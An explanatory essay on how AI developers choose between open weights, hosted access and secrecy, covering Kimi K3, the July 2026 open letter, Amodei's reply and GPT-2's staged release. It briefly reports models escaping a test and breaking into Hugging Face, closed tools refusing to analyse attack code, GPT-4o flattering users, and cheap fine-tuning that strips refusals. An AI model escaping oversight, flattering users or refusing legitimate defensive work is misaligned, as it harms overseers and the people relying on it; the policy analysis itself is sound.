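# How public criticism pulls AI labs in opposing directions on model access

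## What can a developer release or hold back?

Companies that build large AI models decide how much of each model other people may use, inspect or copy. Some critics want them to release the model itself, the data behind it and an account of how the company trained it. Others want them to keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them. One release can rarely satisfy both groups, and the dispute has recurred repeatedly since 2019, when OpenAI delayed full publication of a text generator named GPT-2.

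A developer can publish some parts of a model and keep the rest, so the words "open" and "closed" describe release decisions badly.

### The parts of a model

Kimi K3, a large language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a useful example because Moonshot published some of its parts in July 2026 and held back others. According to Moonshot's own *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, K3 was slightly behind the best closed American models of that month.

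Like any such model, K3 is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the model huge amounts of text and keeps adjusting the weights until the model predicts text well, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, stored in files totaling about 1.56 terabytes. Reading the files is no use, since they contain no instructions a programmer could follow. But anyone with the files and powerful enough computers can run the model without asking permission. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples to improve it at one task or remove a particular behavior. Researchers can also examine the model's internal calculations as it runs, which they can't do through a chat window.

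The weights do not show how the developer made them. For that, outsiders need the training data, the text and images that the model learned from. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of a language model's frequent use of the word "delve", which may come from formal Nigerian English in its training text. People who have only the weights can only guess at the cause, but with the data they could check. They could also search the data for private records or copyrighted books.

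Training code is the set of programs and settings that turned the data into weights. With the data, the code and enough computing power, outsiders can rebuild the model, or build it with one thing changed. Nobel and colleagues imagine a developer who wants to turn a general chat model into a tool for medical diagnosis and change its internal design so that it keeps better track of a patient's history. Fine-tuning cannot make that change, so the developer would have to train a new model from scratch.

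Companies usually describe their training methods in a technical report, and a rival can apply a published method to its own model without access to the original. Publication can be partial here too. 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* found a usable recipe in Moonshot's report, but no figures for the number of chips, the amount of training text or the hours of computing. Moonshot disclosed even less about the data. NVIDIA (2026), which offers K3 on its own service, lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed".

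That list appears in a model card, or system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and restrictions. Customers and regulators can use it to see what the developer looked for and what it found. Laws in California and the European Union now require some disclosure of this kind. Because the card is the developer's own account, outsiders need some access to the model to check it.

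Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called reasoning traces, before they answer. Readers can use these traces to see where an answer went wrong, and competitors can use them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A company that runs its model on its own servers can show, shorten or hide the traces. It loses that control when users download the weights, because they can then produce the traces on their own machines.

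*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) sorts 17 components of an AI model, including weights, training code and datasets, into three classes. A developer could publish everything in the lowest class, including the final weights, without releasing any training code. Only the highest class includes the datasets themselves. People also disagree about how much of this a developer must release for a model to count as "open source."

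### From internal use to open source

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, mapped the options early on in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper places systems from 2018 to 2022 on six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. After GPT-2, large companies gradually moved toward the closed end, while small groups founded on openness were at the open end. The table below adapts these levels to the choices developers face now.

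| Option | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing directly | Everything | Flamingo (Google) |
| Trusted access | Vetted users work with a stronger or less restricted model than the public gets | Choose, watch and drop users | Mythos (Anthropic) |
| Public hosted access | Anyone eligible can send requests through an app or a programming interface (API); some services also offer fine-tuning | Filter, monitor, change or withdraw the model | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
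| Gated research access | Approved researchers download the weights under agreed terms | Turn applicants away; enforce the terms afterwards | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Open weights | Anyone can download, run and alter the model | Set licence terms; offer a newer version | DeepSeek R1, Kimi K3 |
| Full open source | Anyone can also study the data and code and rebuild the model | Offer a newer version | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

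Staged release differs from the other entries on Solaiman's list because it is a schedule, not a level of access. A developer can move through several rows of the table and watch for harm between steps. Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted service in mid-July and published the weights on 27 July. Developers can lose control of the schedule. In 2022, Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

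Gated research access has the same weakness. The developer can vet the people who download the weights, but it cannot see whether they pass the files on. Solaiman judged gating an unreliable technical barrier but thought it still had some value as an obstacle.

### What a developer cannot take back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then in use in ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI put the old version back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this case with gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, whose weights the company published in August 2025. People were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, and OpenAI has no way to replace those copies with another version.

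Hugging Face can delete a model from its site. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, this is a real barrier for casual users, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. These copies also make flaws harder to fix. A developer that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while one that has released the weights can only offer a corrected version and hope that people switch.

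Releasing a model's weights also weakens the developer's safeguards against harmful use. Automatic filters, which scan what users type and what the model produces, run on the servers around the model, as does account monitoring. Someone who downloads the weights is no longer monitored and can switch off any filter that came in the package. Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down certain requests, changes the weights themselves, so it is included in the download, but fine-tuning can remove it. Nobel and colleagues put the cost of removing such guardrails at under $200. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update, cited work that reversed these techniques with fewer than 100 training examples. A well-meaning user can even remove refusals by accident when fine-tuning a model on ordinary data.

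A more promising defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for fine-tuning to restore. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this method is up to ten times as effective as defences that developers add after training. Casper and colleagues are more cautious. They cite studies in which filtering the data sharply reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, but also one in which it had little effect on gpt-oss.

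Safeguards on hosted models can also fail. Users find wordings that get past the filters, and fine-tuning through a hosted service can weaken a model's refusals much as fine-tuning on a private computer can. But the host has a chance to notice, fix the weakness and close the account.

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release "one-directional" for this reason. A lab can therefore withhold weights for a while, as advocates of caution want, and then reconsider, whereas advocates of open weights are asking for something permanent. That is a fair argument for delay when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. It is a weaker argument for indefinite delay, because waiting also causes losses that can't be reversed,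 such as research time for people who needed the model earlier.

### Available is not the same as usable

People may be unable to use a model even after its developer releases it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish availability, whether a developer has released something, from access, whether people can use it. They write that access depends on resources, such as hardware and money; technical usability, such as a simple interface; and utility, such as whether the model works in the user's language.

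Hardware is the most obvious obstacle to running an open-weight model. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B required at least eight specialised chips, costing about $200,000 before servers and electricity. Moonshot's K3 is far larger, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips. K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each fragment of text, which saves computation, but the machine must keep all of them in fast memory. In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, the Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) priced a 64-chip set at about 17 million yuan, well over $2 million, and estimated that it would draw about 45 kilowatts.

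K3 can run on less hardware than recommended. On Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, one user reported running it on 16 NVIDIA H200 chips in two machines, at around 17 tokens (fragments of text) a second for a single request. At roughly $32,000 a chip, the price Solaiman and colleagues used, those chips would cost about half a million dollars. Most people will rent instead. Google Cloud supported K3 from the day of release, and Moonshot's own hosted service charges $15 per million output tokens.

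Distillation can close part of the gap. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, enthusiasts boasted of running it at home on an Apple Mac mini. 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) points out that most of them were not running the full R1. It has 671 billion weights, and the home versions were small models that DeepSeek had distilled from it. Moonshot released no small distilled models with K3.

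Closed models can be easy to use. In a talk on *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) recalled that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 had worked on his plan with ChatGPT, which anyone could use even though its weights were secret. Large open models, meanwhile, are expensive to run, which keeps out researchers and criminals without much money. Whether a model is "open" is therefore a bad guide to how many people will be able to use it.

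### One model, three users

If a developer finishes a model about as large and capable as K3, what could a hospital, a university laboratory and a criminal each do with it?

The hospital wants to summarise patient records. With a hosted model, it can start this week and needs no machines of its own, but it has to send the records to another company's servers, and the provider may alter or retire the model after the hospital has tested it. With open weights, the hospital can keep the records on site, freeze the version it tested and fine-tune it on its own notes. But it then has to spend half a million dollars or more on hardware, find staff to run it and maintain the safeguards itself. If it rents machines to save money, the records go off site again. Full open source would also let the hospital check whether the training data included patients like its own. In principle, it could even rebuild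 the model around medical histories, as in Nobel and colleagues' example, though few hospitals could afford to.

The laboratory studies why models misbehave. Through a hosted service, it can ask questions and count refusals, but it cannot examine the model's internals, and it may be unable to repeat an experiment because the provider has changed the model. With open weights, it can study a fixed model that other laboratories can also examine, and it can test realistically how easily the safeguards can be removed. If it cannot afford the hardware, it will have to study a smaller model. Data and code are more useful to the laboratory than to either of the others, because they allow it to trace a behaviour to its source, or to retrain a small version without one part of the original training and see what changes.

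A criminal who wants help with fraud or breaking into computers may find a hosted model good enough for crude purposes. It is cheap and easy to use, but it refuses some requests, and the company can monitor the account and close it. With open weights, the company can't monitor use, and some fine-tuning can remove the refusals. The cost of hardware is still a barrier, and Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a risk from well-funded groups. Lack of skill is less of a barrier than it seems, because one capable person can remove the safeguards and share the altered model with everyone else. Releasing the training data and code would add little for someone who only wants to use the model, but a group with the money to train its own could use them and put back whatever the developer had filtered out.

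## Who wants more access to models, who wants less, and why?

Open weights would be somewhat useful to hospitals, laboratories and criminals, and people who argue about access usually have one of these users in mind. They also tend to focus on one part of a model, such as its weights or its training data. An author whose books were used for training and a dissident who wants a private assistant may both be angry at AI companies, but publishing the weights would help only the dissident.

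The table lists a person or organisation for each main group. A dash means they made no particular demand on that point.

| Group and example | Weights | Data and methods | Access tiers | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers: Suresh Venkatasubramanian, former White House adviser | Keep open models available, including Chinese ones | — | — | Researchers can study and modify them more freely |
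| Open-source developers: the Linux Foundation | No early restrictions | Investment in shared datasets and tools | — | Many people can find and fix flaws |
| Business customers: Michele Catasta, Replit | Keep Chinese open models on the market | — | — | Competition lowers prices |
| Chip and cloud companies: Nvidia, Microsoft | No early restrictions | Keep ordinary distillation legal | — | Wider use of AI and American leadership |
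| Democracy advocates: Alex Gladstein, Human Rights Foundation | Models that people can run on their own machines | — | Hosted models are unsafe for activists | Companies can read what users type, and governments can demand it |
| Copyright holders: Andrea Bartz, novelist | — | Payment for books used in training | — | Companies copied books without permission |
| Safety researchers: Elizabeth Seger, writing in 2023 | Hold back the most dangerous, at least at first | — | Access for outside researchers and auditors | Some models may do extreme harm, but outsiders must be able to check them |
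| Biosecurity specialists: Kevin Esvelt, MIT | Warns against releasing more capable future models | — | — | Safeguards will not stop people from obtaining pandemic viruses |
| Cybersecurity specialists: Alex Stamos and about 100 others | — | — | Keep the strongest hosted models available | Restrictions take tools away from defenders |
| Closed labs: Anthropic | Test capable models before release | Stop industrial-scale distillation | Early access for vetted organisations | Nobody can recall published weights |

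Catasta and Gladstein want open-weight models for different reasons. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, quotes Catasta, who runs AI at the software company Replit, as welcoming Chinese models because they could push prices down. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, is more worried about privacy. He imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions and a government can later ask for them, but her questions stay on her laptop if she runs a model there. This is still partly a hope, because models small enough for a phone are, Gladstein grants, too weak to run the assistants that activists need.

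Demands about data can conflict even when nobody is worried about misuse. Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic over pirated copies of their books, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, which Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* mentions among the company's troubles. If a lab published a data collection containing such books, it would help researchers trace its model's behaviour, but it would also distribute more copies of the books. A list of titles would be more useful to the authors.

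### Wanting more access and less

Some people want outsiders to see more of a model but want fewer people to have a copy. Seger, who works at the Tony Blair Institute, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. But in 2023 she was lead author of *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which advised developers to hold back the weights of some very capable models, at least initially, and give outsiders other ways to examine them. These positions are compatible because an auditor can inspect a model's internals under an agreement with the developer without anyone else needing a copy.

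Security specialists' views on access differ by field. Esvelt and his co-authors warned in 2023 that releasing the weights of future models would spread the ability to obtain pandemic viruses, however carefully the developer had safeguarded them. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The cybersecurity specialists in the table, about 100 security leaders, demanded a reversal, as The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* recounts. They wanted defenders to be able to use the hosted models again, which Anthropic could allow without publishing any weights.

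Anthropic itself calls for both more and less access to models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Anthropic backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the findings. In contrast, Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) calls on the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

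Hardly anyone openly campaigns for a general ban on open weights. Scott Alexander, a blogger in the AI safety movement, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most safety organisations had stayed neutral. A few had proposed policies that would rule out open weights, but they treated this as a side effect. So the dispute is over conditions, which each side set out in some detail in July 2026.

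### The open letter

In July 2026, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to US policymakers, in the first post on his personal X account. Its 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the signatories did not mention China or Moonshot.

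OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed the letter over the weekend. PPC Land counted 77 signatories by about 27 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft (2026), which hosts the letter, reported more than 270 a day later. By then the list included Amazon, Intel, AMD and many software companies. Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios.

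The signatories first argue that open models widen access, because a startup or a university can build on one instead of training its own, and pay frontier prices only for problems that need a frontier model. They also expect more competition, since many organisations can adapt and sell the same model, and expect that competition to spread to chips, cloud services and applications. Customers also gain the control over data and model that the hospital wanted, and can change suppliers without starting again.

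Their argument about defence is more contentious. They write that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably strong models to detect attacks and rehearse their responses. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that a country relying on a few of them is vulnerable if any one fails. They compare open models with open-source software, where many people can examine the code and fix its flaws.

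They also concede that open weights bring "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of the weights on release, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They never conclude that a developer should withhold weights, and they name no capability dangerous enough to justify it.

They make fairly modest requests of the government, asking for more computing power for startups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They do not ask any company to publish anything, so a closed lab could sign without changing its plans. The signatures of Google and OpenAI are therefore weak evidence that either company means to release its best models.

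The passage that surprised Willison defends distillation as a normal technique for improving models. The signatories distinguish it from unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models, which they would address through targeted legal and commercial measures. OpenAI signed even though, as Axios reported, it had warned policymakers about distillation.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement that the company published. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights expand access, give customers greater control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He also agreed that targeted measures were the right answer to distillation. He thought it would be pointless to ban American companies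 from using Chinese models, because legitimate American businesses are rarely the ones likely to misuse a model.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. This fear applies whether or not the weights are public, and a model that Chinese developers trained in secret for the army might be the most dangerous of all. His second concern is misuse by criminals and terrorists. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed models in this respect, because developers cannot easily guard, monitor or withdraw them.

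He did not accept the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thought the opposite at least as likely. He added the word "necessarily" himself. The signatories had written that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, so he was answering a stronger claim than they had made.

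He gives an example from biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid vaccines.

Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese labs come within months of the American frontier with fewer chips. He also wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks, meaning the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. He spoke favourably of industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those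 from startups and universities.

The chip and distillation measures are meant to limit what foreign labs can build, while the tests would restrict what any lab may release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also looks for points where controls still work. The testing proposal is the hardest of the three to carry out. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government. He thinks this is possible, at least for biological weapons, because China has its own reasons to fear them. If China refused, an American testing law could not stop a lab in Beijing from publishing another model like K3.

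### Do open weights help defenders more than attackers?

The two sides are partly addressing different problems when they discuss safeguards, because open weights make them easier to study but harder to enforce. Researchers can find a weakness in an open model and publish a fix, as the signatories say, but an attacker has no reason to install it.

The signatories and Amodei also have different attacks in mind, so they could both be right. The signatories discuss cybersecurity and never mention biology, while Amodei's one worked example is biological.

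At least one cybersecurity incident supports the signatories' case. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, closed American tools refused to analyse the attacker's code. An open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did so instead, reviewing more than 17,000 actions, The Next Web reports. One incident cannot show who gains more overall, but it exposes a weakness in the closed labs' alternative of giving trusted defenders hosted access. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations early use of its cyber models to find and fix flaws. This arrangement fails if the model refuses the task or the service goes offline, as Fable and Mythos did for nearly three weeks in June.

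The timing supports Amodei's argument, though. Hedlin notes that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Defenders who can use the closed models have that long to find and repair flaws before anyone can download an equally capable model and attack with it. So the better argument for open weights is that defenders need a model nobody can switch off. That claim is narrower than the letter's, and an open model somewhat behind the frontier may be enough to meet that need.

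Biology is harder because a vaccine takes much longer than a software patch. Alexander takes the danger seriously but doubts that it would arrive without warning. In Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks by non-state groups, the median attack killed nobody, and AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. He expects that even a small AI-assisted attack would panic the government into banning open weights. He also raises the best objection to his view, that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack before a large one.

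A second problem is that a ban after the first attack would stop new releases but would not recall the weights the attacker had used, or any similar ones already on other people's disks. Alexander's plan depends on the last model released before the ban being only slightly dangerous.

### Who has to prove what?

The signatories object to the assumption that closed systems are safer by default. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", so people who want a restriction would first have to show that harm has occurred. Amodei wants developers to submit to a test of what a model can do before anyone releases it.

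The letter's concession counts against its rule where the harm could be severe, because the weights are already out by the time anyone has demonstrated the harm. The rule makes more sense for fraud, harassment and ordinary hacking, where damage is likely to build up gradually and early restrictions would greatly hinder legitimate users.

Amodei also does not say what happens to a model that fails under his rule. If an open model and a closed one were equally good at writing attack software, the closed one might pass because its developer can filter requests and shut accounts. The open one cannot rely on either safeguard, so applying the same requirement to both could block only the open model. In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, the software developer Xe Iaso (2026) argues that advocating such a requirement amounts to advocating a ban. Alexander noticed a similar problem in Amodei's praise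 for open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", since the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year.

Amodei answers that testing should settle how much extra risk open models carry and whether developers can reduce it. He points to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which may make open models safer. His answer is reasonable on risk but less convincing on defence, which he also wants to settle by testing before release. Testing how well a model finds flaws in hospital software doesn't measure how quickly hospitals will repair them.

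Signing the letter does not show where a company stands on testing. Calcalist reported that OpenAI had urged the Trump administration to make security tests mandatory for new models, yet OpenAI also signed the letter. In practice, the administration has leaned toward the signatories' position. Over the summer it told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront in Washington* (2026).

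### Who profits from each argument?

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to protect established companies from competition. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, says Anthropic uses fear to get rules that only it can easily meet. Bill Gurley, another investor, said Anthropic refused to sign for commercial reasons, since open weights compete with what it sells. Anthropic also has a grievance, because the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3, according to The Next Web.

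Amodei acknowledged in his reply that banning Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this had never been his goal. He gave a fuller answer on X in August. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Amodei said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models.

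These exemptions are good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that Anthropic wants to burden startups with paperwork. They are a weaker answer to a rival like Moonshot, whose models are advanced enough to fall under the rules. Amodei also gave up fairly little by opposing the ban, because his measures on chips and distillation would slow down the same Chinese competitors. Kahn defends Amodei more broadly by comparing the rules to food safety regulation. Large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules.

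The signatories have at least as much money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and every company that hosts its own model is a potential customer. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large Nvidia customers, are trying to depend on it less, partly by building their own chips. Artzi observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia would do well if there were many AI developers and none were strong enough to design chips. Replit builds its product on other companies' models and gains when those get cheaper. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models and data.

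In the letter, the signatories acknowledge part of this by listing competition in chips, cloud services and applications among the benefits. They argue that customers also gain, through lower prices and more choice, and Amodei largely agrees. On misuse, Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) quotes Nvidia's reply that the risks "are not unique to open systems" and need managing wherever companies deploy advanced AI. That is true, but it leaves out the differences that the signatories concede in the letter.

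Commercial interest does not explain everyone's position. OpenAI and Google sell access to closed models just as Anthropic does, and they signed. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have been more worried about the government deciding which models companies can offer. Her interpretation fits the summer's events, since the government had just forced Anthropic's models off the market. At most, commercial interest helps explain why each company stresses certain arguments. Judging whether K3's successor would make it easier to produce a pandemic virus requires other evidence.

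### Concentration of power

Many supporters of open weights would hold their view even if closed models were perfectly safe. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that a handful of companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier and what research they may do. Sacks more bluntly rejects Amodei's view that frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, saying that it is too powerful to centralise.

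Amodei accepts that AI concentrates power but blames the cost of computing, since models improve as developers spend more on them. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei thinks open weights merely shift power to whoever has the most chips. Amodei would rather constrain the leading companies through institutions such as the courts and a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. He says these constraints can leave room for open models.

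He is right about training, which only a few organisations can afford at this scale, but he is less persuasive about use. A customer who cannot afford 64 chips can rent K3 from any of several hosts, and if one raises its price or closes the account, the customer can switch to another host and keep using the same model. Fable's users had no such choice in June. Institutions also protect people only in places where those institutions work, and Gladstein's dissident cannot count on her country's courts to keep her questions private.

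Still, open weights can leave a lot of power with the companies that supply the hardware and services around the model. In September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). The deal would give the leading seller of AI chips ownership of the main website for downloading open models.

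## What did OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 show?

Amodei had been on the cautious side of this argument since at least 2019. He and six others wrote OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), which introduced GPT-2 and explained why OpenAI, then a non-profit, would not publish most of it.

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous model. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. Given an opening line about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued in the style of a news report. In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Lowe (2019), a doctoral student and former OpenAI intern, called the result incredible. He had once searched his own models' output for a single plausible sentence. But the story had obvious mistakes, such as giving the unicorns one horn in one sentence and four in the next. OpenAI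 reported that about half the samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It therefore published a paper, a much smaller model with about 124 million weights, and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the full model. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and give everyone time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months, but did not promise to release the rest.

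### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI later described its February release of GPT-2 as the first step of a staged release, but it announced that policy only in May. MIT Technology Review treated the announcement as a change of position. The third step came with OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019), a review posted on 20 August. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) covered the last step on 5 November.

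| Date in 2019 | Weights in the model released | What OpenAI had considered | What else it released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Possible misuses, and samples of the model's writing | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Ease of use, signs of misuse, and how soon others would publish similar models | Samples of text from all four sizes |
| 20 August | 774 million | First credibility study, detection tests, and talks with groups that had copied GPT-2 | First full report and a template for sharing agreements |
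| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Second credibility study, extremist propaganda tests, and further monitoring | A detector and an updated report |

Between releases, OpenAI shared the larger models with outside researchers under legal agreements. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the generated text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use it. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect generated text.

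### The charge of publicity

The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from the press. Wired's headline was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", a stronger claim than anything in OpenAI's post. But OpenAI had helped create the coverage. According to The Next Web, the company briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so that their stories appeared on the same day. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had.

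VentureBeat reported that Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, called OpenAI's approach counterproductive. In a blog post, Zachary Lipton, another machine-learning researcher, wrote that she had also accused the lab of using GPT-2's supposed danger as clickbait. Lipton thought OpenAI had probably orchestrated the media campaign, though he allowed that its staff might be sincerely worried. He considered GPT-2 good but ordinary work that any of tens of labs might match in a month or two, so he could not see what withholding it achieved.

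Lowe pointed out that a non-profit could turn press coverage into donations, and that OpenAI had clearly sought the coverage. He concluded that outsiders could not know its main motive, though he knew many of the people involved and believed them. OpenAI's charter, published nearly a year earlier, had predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, so the worry was older than the GPT-2 headlines. The embargo shows that OpenAI wanted attention, but not that it withheld the weights to get it.

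### Too little or too much

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, objected to OpenAI's secrecy on scientific grounds in The Gradient. He argued that researchers make fast progress when they can build on each other's models, and that they need to reproduce surprising results before they trust them. He feared that other labs would copy OpenAI's secrecy. He also thought secrecy was the wrong defence against deception. In his view, Photoshop did little damage because everyone knows that people can fake photographs, and he expected readers to become similarly sceptical of text. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

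Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that text was different because people rely on it for almost all online communication. His main example was astroturfing, or faking public support. Someone had flooded an American regulator with comments against net neutrality, and the repeated wording revealed that they were fake. GPT-2 could write endless comments, each worded differently. Zelikman conceded that the governments and large companies with the most to gain could train their own version.

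Others asked whether OpenAI had already published too much. Howard (2019), a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the hard part of a new technology is usually showing that something can be done. If so, OpenAI revealed the most useful information when it described its results. Howard did not conclude that OpenAI should have kept quiet, and Lowe only asked whether it should have withheld the paper too.

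Howard also estimated that copying the model would cost around $50,000, or perhaps twice that allowing for mistakes. A foreign government trying to disrupt an election could easily afford this, but many small organisations that might want to study or defend against the model could not.

### Two students copy the model

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, published a 1.5-billion-weight copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They followed OpenAI's description of its training data, collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Most of their code came from Grover, a similar model built by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI to study fake news.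 Their model predicted words about as well as GPT-2 did on most of the standard text collections they tried.

This result supported several critics. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI failures, concludes that a criminal with enough skill and computing power could have copied the model in the same way, using what OpenAI had published and other open tools. The result also gave some support to Zhang's complaint about science, because Gokaslan and Cohen had repeatedly tried and failed to get details of the model and its evaluation from OpenAI, and could not tell whether they had filtered their data as OpenAI had.

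The copy appeared about six months after the announcement, partly because of technical difficulty and partly because other groups held back. By 20 August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built one and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He later admitted in *Addendum* that his tests of its quality were flawed, so models described as replications did not always match GPT-2. Still, OpenAI's delay depended on the restraint of everyone who could build a good copy, and a single team's release was enough to end it.

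OpenAI then waited until November to release its own version. Other developers had released larger models by then, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release. If the Brown model was comparable, the delay of those last two months or so gave the public very little protection.

### Could readers or software spot the text?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch ran the credibility studies. In the first, a person picked the most readable of GPT-2's continuations of a New York Times article. In one group of readers, 72% found the chosen text credible, compared with 83% for real Times articles.

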